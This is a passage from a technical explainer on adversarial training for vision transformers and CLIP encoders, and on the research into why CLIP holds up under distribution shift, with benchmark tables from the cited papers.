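The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution. Each training step processes a batch of images as follows.

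1. Hold the weights fixed and run a few rounds of PGD on every image.
2. Feed the perturbed images to the network and compute the loss for the correct labels.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and discard the perturbations.

The next batch gets new perturbations, computed against the updated weights.

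A linear classifier shows what such a step changes. In the earlier example, a dog photo had a score of 2 in favour of "dog" over "wolf", and an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the score by about 2.4. The loss is 0.13 on the clean photo and 0.89 on the attacked one, so the attacked photo changes the weights far more. For a dog photo, gradient descent changes the weight $w_i$ of pixel value $x_i$ in proportion to $x_i-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. For a wolf photo the signs are reversed. If the classifier errs equally on both animals, the average push on a positive weight is proportional to

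$$\bar x_i^{\,\text{dog}}-\bar x_i^{\,\text{wolf}}-2\epsilon .$$

Suppose a pixel's value averages 125 out of 255 in dog photos and 120 in wolf photos. Ordinary training raises the pixel's weight because the difference helps tell the animals apart. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 can shift the averages to 121 and 124. The pixel is then evidence for the wrong animal, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. If the averages differed by 20, they would still differ by 12 after the attack, and the pixel would keep a positive weight.

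This also suggests why making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy. A classifier that combines thousands of faint differences may classify clean photos very well, but it is easy to attack.

### Why the usual recipe failed on vision transformers

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested training recipes on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without gradient clipping, their ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy on both datasets, which is chance. Its gradients had exploded at the start of training. Clipping scales any gradient longer than 1 down to length 1, which limits how far one bad batch can move the weights. With clipping, ViT-B reached 48.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette. DeiT-S also collapsed without clipping and recovered with it, but Swin-B trained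 successfully without it.

The ViT underfitted when trained from random weights, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. Starting from a network pretrained to classify clean ImageNet photos raised the final robust accuracy by about 16 points on average. Pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21k did not help more.

The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. Developers usually train ViTs with AdamW, but ViT-B scored 2.9 points higher on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent. On Imagenette the difference was only 0.2 points. However, AdamW combined with a learning rate that falls in steps reduced Swin-B to chance on both datasets.

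Heavy data augmentation can also make training collapse. According to Singh and colleagues, Bai and colleagues had this problem when comparing ViTs and ResNets, and solved it by gradually strengthening the augmentation. Singh and colleagues found that a network already trained on clean photos can be trained with heavy augmentation from the first epoch. Training failed when they used the same augmentation on a randomly initialised ConvNeXt, so the problem is not specific to self-attention.

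They also used a convolutional stem instead of cutting the image into patches. In a ViT, the stem is four small convolution layers that each halve the resolution, so the transformer still receives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. The table shows the cumulative effect of the changes for a small ViT on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training recipe | Clean, patches | Robust, patches | Clean, stem | Robust, stem |
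|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 61.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| Added: pretraining on clean ImageNet | 66.8 | 39.1 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| Added: heavy augmentation | 65.2 | 39.2 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| Extended to 300 epochs | 69.2 | 44.0 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

Pretraining gave the largest gain. Heavy augmentation may be what made extending training to 300 epochs worthwhile, even though it seems useless at 50. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from doubling their training from 40 to 80 epochs, but they used small datasets and light augmentation, and a network can soon overfit under those conditions. Their advice against long training therefore does not apply to ImageNet.

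Mo and colleagues also proposed two changes to early training that use the ViT's structure. One randomly stops the gradient through some attention blocks, and the other removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. They report that both improve robustness further.

### More data and the best current figures

Robust ViTs can be trained on small datasets, which long seemed unsuitable for them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) added images from a diffusion model to the training data. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, which they report as 3.9 and 1.4 points above the previous best. Their ViT-B/2, which uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels, beat a WideResNet with three times as many parameters.

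The advantage over CNNs is less clear than the title suggests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, reports that a larger WideResNet from 2024 scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. That model uses MeanSparse, a post-training method whose scores on other leaderboard tracks fell under further testing. The evidence supports a near tie, which is still a large change from when ViTs seemed unsuitable for such small images.

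The following ImageNet figures, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, come from a copy of RobustBench's table on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, MIMIR (masked-image pretraining) | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| Swin-L, 300 epochs | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 58.92 |
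| Swin-L combined with ConvNeXtV2-L (MixedNUTS) | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 77.00 | 57.70 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| ViT-B, Mo and colleagues' recipe | 68.38 | 34.40 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 |

The two ViT-B entries are a year apart and differ by 20 points, much more than the gap between the best transformer and the best CNN. The training recipe has therefore mattered more than the choice between a transformer and a CNN.

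Bunzel's survey ranks the MeanSparse model first on ImageNet, with 62.12% accuracy, because the survey uses only AutoAttack results. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy found under any attack, which probably explains its lower figure of 58.92%. The MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-100 is likewise lower in RobustBench's table (42.25%) than in the survey (44.78%). A method that leads under AutoAttack can therefore lose its lead under a stronger attack.

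AdvXL, which is not in this table, has one billion parameters and was trained on one billion images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that it reaches 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, 11 points above the leaderboard's best model, a Swin-L with about 197 million parameters. AdvXL increased both model size and data, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

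### Two objectives for CLIP's image encoder

A CLIP encoder has no fixed list of classes, so adversarial training needs another definition of an error. The methods TeCoA and FARE use different definitions, but both fine-tune the pretrained image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged.

TeCoA trains on labelled images and uses a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. Let $t_k$ be the embedding of the text for class $k$, and $\tau$ the temperature. TeCoA finds the perturbation that makes the right text least probable, then adjusts the encoder to make it more probable again:

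$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t_k)/\tau}} .$$

FARE needs no labels or texts. With $f_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, it keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the original embedding of the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

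Any embedding of a dog photo satisfies TeCoA's objective if it lies much closer to "dog" than to the other class texts. The encoder can therefore lose information about the dog's breed or the words on its collar without penalty, as long as no class text depends on that information. FARE's objective penalises the encoder for losing any such information that the original embedding contained.

FARE also protects texts that never appear in training. Scale the original embedding $v$ to length 1, and put the perturbed embedding $u$ on the same scale. For any text vector $t$ of length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

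$$|u\cdot t-v\cdot t|\le\|u-v\| .$$

In the invented example, the dog photo's similarity to "dog" exceeded its similarity to "wolf" by 0.04. If an attacker can only move the photo's embedding by less than 0.02, each similarity changes by less than 0.02, so the label stays the same. The same is true for any two texts whose similarities to the photo differ by at least 0.04. But FARE's training only limits how far the embedding moves for the images and attacks used in training, so it gives no guarantee for new photos.

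A practical advantage of FARE is that its encoder can replace CLIP in an existing model such as LLaVA, whose language model has learned to process CLIP's original vectors. Neither objective trains the text encoder, so neither addresses attacks that change the words of a caption.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, compared these methods and several successors on a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They fine-tuned the model on Tiny-ImageNet with each method and averaged its zero-shot accuracy over 15 other datasets. The attack was 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget.

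| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.7 | 6.6 |
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 |
| FARE | 58.7 | 17.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 |
| SAFT-L | 55.3 | 35.4 |

FARE kept far more clean accuracy than TeCoA but resisted attacks on classification less well, as their objectives would suggest. FARE also did better on clean images than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet can make the encoder worse at other tasks, while FARE trains it to keep its embeddings close to the originals, so this lead does not mean that robustness improved CLIP.

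PMG-AFT also keeps the new encoder's outputs close to those of the original, while TGA-ZSR uses attention guided by the text. Zhang and colleagues' SAFT changes the texts. They had found that perturbations aimed at "a photo of a platypus" and similar templates often failed against richer descriptions. For six animal classes, the perturbations always lowered the image's similarity to the template, but lowered its similarity to descriptions written by a language model only 64.8% of the time. They lowered a third measure, which also compares parts of the image with such descriptions, only 28.6% of the time.

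SAFT therefore perturbs images to lower their average similarity to five descriptions of the class, and trains the encoder to restore it. To remove invented details, it keeps only the descriptions whose embeddings are closest to the class name's. Without this filter, robust accuracy fell from 35.4% to 33.6%. SAFT-L gets its descriptions from a language model given only the class name, and SAFT-M gets them from a model also given example images.

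SAFT's lead over earlier methods is uncertain. SAFT-L beat TGA-ZSR by 3.9 points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack. That smaller gap is hard to trust because PMG-AFT scored higher on ImageNet under AutoAttack (19.2%) than under PGD (15.0%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet instead, PMG-AFT was the most robust method, but its clean accuracy was 8.7 points below SAFT-M's.

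### Robust encoders inside a multimodal model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether a robust encoder makes a whole vision-language model robust. They put different encoders into LLaVA and attacked the complete model through its written answers. The strongest attack first ran Auto-PGD against several correct captions or answers, then attacked the images that had withstood it again at higher numerical precision. The table gives results for this attack at 8/255. Captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, and answers by percentage accuracy.

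| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
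| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Sim-CLIP is another method that keeps the encoder close to CLIP's original embeddings. AdvXL-G went through two stages of adversarial training, first on image-text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet labels. AdvXLCLIP-L went through only the image-text stage. It did better than AdvXL-G on every measure in the table, which suggests that the ImageNet stage removes information a language model can use.

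Malik and colleagues conclude that FARE and Sim-CLIP are limited by having to stay compatible with the original CLIP. They may be right, but AdvXLCLIP-L was also adversarially trained on web-scale data, while the other two were adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Training a FARE encoder on the same web data would separate the two explanations. The comparison with the ViT-B/16 is also confounded, because that network is smaller and was trained on far fewer images.

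*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's answers to train the encoder. A small vision-language model describes each photo before and after an attack. Training makes the normal description more likely for the clean photo and the misleading one less likely for the attacked photo. A second objective rewards the correct description of the attacked photo. Only the encoder's weights change, so developers can later use the encoder in a larger model. In Malik and colleagues' tests, AdPO improved on FARE but was similarly limited under their strongest attack.

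Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LLaVA's language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. With the original CLIP encoder, this made everything worse. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under the strongest attack were zero. The encoder was frozen, so a perturbed dog photo could still reach the language model as vectors that represent something else. Training on wrong vectors paired with right answers may teach the language model to rely less on the image.

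The same training helped when the encoder was robust, as the table's last row shows. Updating the encoder's weights during this stage, rather than freezing them, reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The robust models also produced much less toxic text under image jailbreaks, though none of their training targeted jailbreaks.

### The price in accuracy and computation

Papers on robust models usually report the models' clean accuracy but not the accuracy of the same networks after ordinary training. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with their ordinarily trained counterparts and found that the robust versions were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Individual results ranged from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The average drop was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, counting only exact matches of architecture under an $L_\infty$ budget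 of 8/255.

The ImageNet figure may understate the loss in clean accuracy, because Bunzel used results from an older training recipe for many of the ordinary networks, although improved versions exist. But the average also includes outdated early robust models, which could overstate the loss. The mean clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

One way to recover clean accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does. MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy in the RobustBench table, 2.9 points above that of the most robust model, and its robust accuracy is only about one point lower.

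The loss also varies by task. When FARE replaced CLIP in LLaVA, the caption score on COCO fell by about 10%, but accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, fell by 28%. With Sim-CLIP, it fell by 42%. Reading small print depends on the kind of fine detail that a perturbation can change, so an encoder that learns to ignore such detail may read poorly.

Adversarial pretraining on web data greatly reduces this loss. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger encoder, had an average clean caption score of 100.0, almost the same as with the original CLIP, and scored 42.3% on TextVQA, compared with 42.9% with CLIP. But this gain in clean accuracy required a huge amount of adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute.

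Each round of PGD requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires another of each. Training with $K$ rounds therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much compute as ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Mo and colleagues used ten rounds, which takes about eleven times the compute, and Singh and colleagues used two rounds of Auto-PGD, which takes about three times. More rounds are not always better, since Malik and colleagues got their best results with three and slightly worse ones with five.

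"Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra computation by repeating each batch several times and using every backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. As a result, the perturbation is always based on the weights from one step earlier.

### Attacks outside the trained threat model

Singh and colleagues' small ViT, trained against $L_\infty$ changes, kept only 15.1% accuracy under an $L_1$ attack. A convolutional stem raised this to 26.7%, and raised accuracy under $L_2$ attacks from 37.5% to 50.4%. Accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack used in training rose by only 4 points. More data and larger models also help. AdvXL, which uses both, improved on the best earlier $L_\infty$-trained models by about 14 points under $L_2$ and 13 under $L_1$.

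Developers can also train against several norms at once, but the resulting model is weaker under each norm than one trained for it alone.

A larger budget or a stronger search can defeat a model even within the same norm. Malik and colleagues trained their FARE encoder at 4/255. Its average caption score in LLaVA fell from 87.6 on clean images to 55.0 under a single run of Auto-PGD at 4/255, and to 39.0 at 8/255. The stronger multi-stage attack reduced it to 13.0, also at 8/255.

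### Perturbations that transfer better

A robust model can also be useful for attacking other models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures with free adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions. They generated perturbations on four small networks, including a ViT, and tested them on eight larger ones. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the attack averaged gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels. The table shows the target models' accuracy, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

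| Perturbation made on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary models | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Adversarial training protected the targets well against perturbations from ordinary models, but perturbations from robust models reduced their accuracy by another 35 points. For ordinary targets, the additional drop was 6 points. The comparison is sound within each kind of target because the same networks faced both sets of perturbations. Comparing the 35-point drop with the 6-point drop is riskier because robust and ordinary models start from different clean accuracies.

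The linear example suggests a possible reason. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, so an attack has to change stronger features, which other networks are more likely to share. The budget in this test was large enough to make such changes, but it was twice the largest budget common in training. The effect may be smaller at 4/255.

Publishing a robust model's weights lets anyone use them to attack other systems, and the risk is greatest for other robust models. This risk doesn't cancel the benefit of adversarial training, but a test that uses only ordinary models as surrogates will overestimate how safe a robust model is from transfer attacks.

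### Defences added at test time

Because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, some researchers leave the model unchanged and modify the input or prompt at inference. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before passing it to LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. Under their strongest attack, this raised performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, while performance on clean images hardly changed.

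They also tested the defence against an attacker who expects the noise and averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and it still helped. The noise seems to work by undoing part of the attack, since it raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. For their robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little to raise it.

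However, the protection did not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and Malik and colleagues recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know exactly how the image is processed at test time. Changing the text prompt helped even less. Warning the model that the image might be adversarial, or adding random words, gave only marginal gains with the ordinary encoder under the strong attack, although an earlier study with a weaker attack had found improvements.

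Other test-time defences for CLIP tune the text prompt for each image, or look for a small change to the image that stabilises its embedding. RobustBench does not accept these defences because they involve random steps or an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues criticise such defences, except those with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

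The min-max objective requires a network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of each training photo. It does not directly constrain the network's labels for images farther away, so two networks can both satisfy it and still disagree about an image between two categories.

Reznik and colleagues generated images of this kind in 2026, using four classifiers that had all been adversarially trained at 4/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 62.3% under AutoAttack on 1,000 photos. On images made so that two classifiers would disagree, each classifier agreed with people about half the time, which the pairing almost guarantees. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to classify.

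A fairer test uses pictures designed to make two other classifiers disagree. All four models, two CNNs and two transformers, did better than chance on these pictures but predicted people's answers less well than other people did. Taking confidence into account revealed a weak match with people for the two CNNs on the pictures aimed at them, but not for the two transformers.

Adversarial training may still bring networks somewhat closer to human vision. In an earlier study by Golan and colleagues, which used small images, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model when its output differed from an ordinary model's. The 2026 results show that the match with human vision is still far from complete, even in models near the top of the leaderboard.

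## Why CLIP holds up under distribution shift

In 2021, CLIP's developers at OpenAI tested their zero-shot models on seven sets of unmodified images that differ from ImageNet's photos, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes about five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. The best CLIP model matched that network on ImageNet but lost much less accuracy on the shifted images, and CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. For a hypothetical classifier that fell from 76% on ImageNet to 46% under shift, closing 75% of the gap would raise the lower accuracy to 68.5%.

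Part of CLIP's advantage came from its flexible class list. One of the seven sets, Youtube-BB, has a class for people, which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet classifier can only get these images right by answering "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", while CLIP can use the text "person". Writing class names to suit each set raised CLIP's average effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

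The rest is harder to explain because CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in many ways. CLIP's developers suspected that a model never trained on ImageNet can't rely on patterns that hold only in ImageNet. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's embeddings did remove most of the advantage, but they acknowledged that the training images or the captions could also be responsible.

### Separating the captions from the pictures

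In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the contrastive loss and the text used at test time.

Training set size was the easiest explanation to rule out, because adding data from the same source improves accuracy under distribution shift only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicts.

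To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed photos with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photos come from Flickr, so they retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that the uploaders had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photos, and for 94% of these the text includes the name of the class.

They then trained one ResNet-50 on these photos and their captions with CLIP's loss, and another on the photos and their labels as an ordinary classifier. The caption-trained network reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the classifier. But on most of the shifted sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from captions had not made the network more robust.

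Because half a million captions might be too few for a model to learn much from language, Fang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset that produces robust CLIP models. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photos. They started with an image network trained on these photos with SimCLR, which uses no text and teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 11% of the photos, and fine-tuned the network as a classifier.

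| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels found in captions | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although one had no text encoder. This shows that a model can match CLIP's robustness on this dataset without learning a shared space for images and text. The experiment does not remove language completely, because the labels still came from captions.

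*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the image embeddings of most robust CLIP models contained a few values far larger than the rest, even when the encoder was a ResNet. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions and ordinary ImageNet classifiers had no such values. The ImageNet-Captions models represented as wide a range of human concepts as the robust ones, which suggests that captions enrich what a network represents without making it robust. The large values may indicate robustness, but their absence doesn't rule it out, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lose them and still keep some of their robustness advantage.

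### The loss and the prompts

SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, so the YFCC experiment cannot rule out that loss as a cause of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tested SimCLRv2 and similar image-only methods, all trained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. A contrastive loss is therefore not enough to explain CLIP's robustness when the training images come from ImageNet.

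The study tested one trained CLIP model with more than a hundred variations of the test-time text, including bare class names, OpenAI's templates, synonyms and even random words around the class name. Some variations seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy.

Making a model less accurate can make it appear more robust. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.2% under shift lies on the illustrative line that subtracts 0.6 on the logit scale. If random guesses among 1,000 classes replace half of its answers, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 31.1%, because the guesses are almost always wrong. The line predicts only 24.8% under shift for a model with 37.5% on ImageNet, so the damaged model appears to have gained 6.3 points of effective robustness. The prompts that seemed to help CLIP followed the same pattern.

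That left the training images as the main cause, and Fang and colleagues concluded that the images' greater diversity made CLIP robust. Their experiments support the role of the images better than the role of diversity, which they did not vary separately.

### Why mixing sources did not add up

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images: YFCC, LAION (a large open collection from web pages), Conceptual Captions, Reddit, Shutterstock and Wikipedia. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy. On the other tests, the best source depended on the shift. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects.

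Variety in the training data does not seem to make models robust by itself. A model trained on 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION had a robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Training on all 30 million images gave the same line relating accuracy under shift to standard accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the proportions of the two sources, this line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

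Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing their training data. A developer can therefore estimate how a new data source would change robustness without retraining on the combined dataset.

These results count against a simple version of the diversity explanation. Adding a data source helps with a particular shift only if the new data is better for that shift than the existing data. Otherwise, the new data dilutes the benefit. More data can still raise accuracy along the line, so a diluted mixture isn't necessarily a worse training set.

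### Removing images close to the tests

The term "distribution shift" can be misleading for CLIP. ImageNet-Sketch is unlike ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common. CLIP's developers checked 35 evaluation datasets for images that also appeared in the training data, and found that the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They were looking for duplicates, so they could have missed images that were merely similar, such as two different drawings of the same kind of dog.

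In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test on LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. They measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity: a CLIP model classified 35% of sketches correctly when the training data held nothing similar, and up to 69% when it held a duplicate.

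That correlation could arise because common subjects are both easier and better represented, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar ImageNet training photo and removed every LAION image $x$ that was more similar still:

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

One study started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's photos. It then created reduced datasets by removing web images that were closer to a test image than the nearest ImageNet photo was, and trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each. The last three columns of the table show accuracy.

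| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by about a tenth, to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not explain this advantage and that CLIP must have learned more general features from its large and varied dataset.

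They also noted that the test is limited because removing dog sketches that resemble the test images leaves sketches of other animals, from which a model could still learn what drawings look like.

### Removing a whole style

Most of the same researchers closed that gap a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They divided images into photos, which keep fine texture, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, which mostly have flat or simplified texture. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, with a third category for ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted into each category belonged there.

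Sorting the 200 million images and leaving out the doubtful ones gave 57 million photos (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). At least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. The 2023 experiment removed everything close to the six test sets from its dataset, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

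| Training images | Photos | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The strict sorting had also removed ambiguous images, which could have contributed to the drop. Putting back only clear renditions (middle row) restored the full accuracy, so their absence is enough to explain the drop. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that a larger set of photos would close the gap.

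The two studies' measurements are compatible, although the 2024 study presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. To classify sketches well, CLIP needs examples of the style in its training data, but not near-copies of the test images. The 2023 models still trained on millions of images in that style, which probably account for much of their remaining 30-point advantage. The share is uncertain because those models also trained on over three times as many images overall.

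CLIP generalises to some extent. Models trained on more photos needed far fewer training renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so features learned from photos carry over to drawings. On photo tests such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a model trained only on photos had the same effective robustness as one trained on the full web data. Seeing drawings during training therefore cannot explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photos.

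CLIP's accuracy depends on how often it saw the subject in training, as well as the style. Udandarao et al. (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that accuracy on a concept rises by about the same amount each time its frequency in the training data grows tenfold, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy can be poor when examples of a concept are almost absent. OpenAI's researchers found hardly any images resembling handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and CLIP read only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels.

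### Changing the reference dataset

CLIP's effective robustness also depends on the reference dataset, which is nearly always ImageNet. Classifiers trained on ImageNet have an advantage on that dataset, which can make CLIP look more robust by comparison.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of reference test set can change which models look more robust. It compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The CLIP models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the CLIP models' line when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC-15M.

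To avoid favouring either group, Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy under shift from both references together. With $x$ and $y$ for a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction is

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b,$$

a plane instead of a line. The table shows the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images.

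| Shifted set | ImageNet as reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

Across all the models compared, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the plane, which uses both references, explained 98%.

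Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers when accuracy on a LAION test set is taken into account, but CLIP's higher accuracy on sketches is still real. The LAION test set is a sample of web images, so it probably contains some renditions such as sketches, and accuracy on it partly measures how well a model handles them. Adjusting for that accuracy therefore removes some of the effect that the 2024 experiment found by changing the training data. Both results suggest that CLIP does well on renditions because they are closer to its training data than to ImageNet.

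Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep ImageNet as their reference, because they want to know why models with similar ImageNet accuracy differ so much elsewhere. That is also the practical question for someone choosing between two models. The two-reference method also requires knowing each model's training distribution, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data are private.

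### Distortions that are rare on the web

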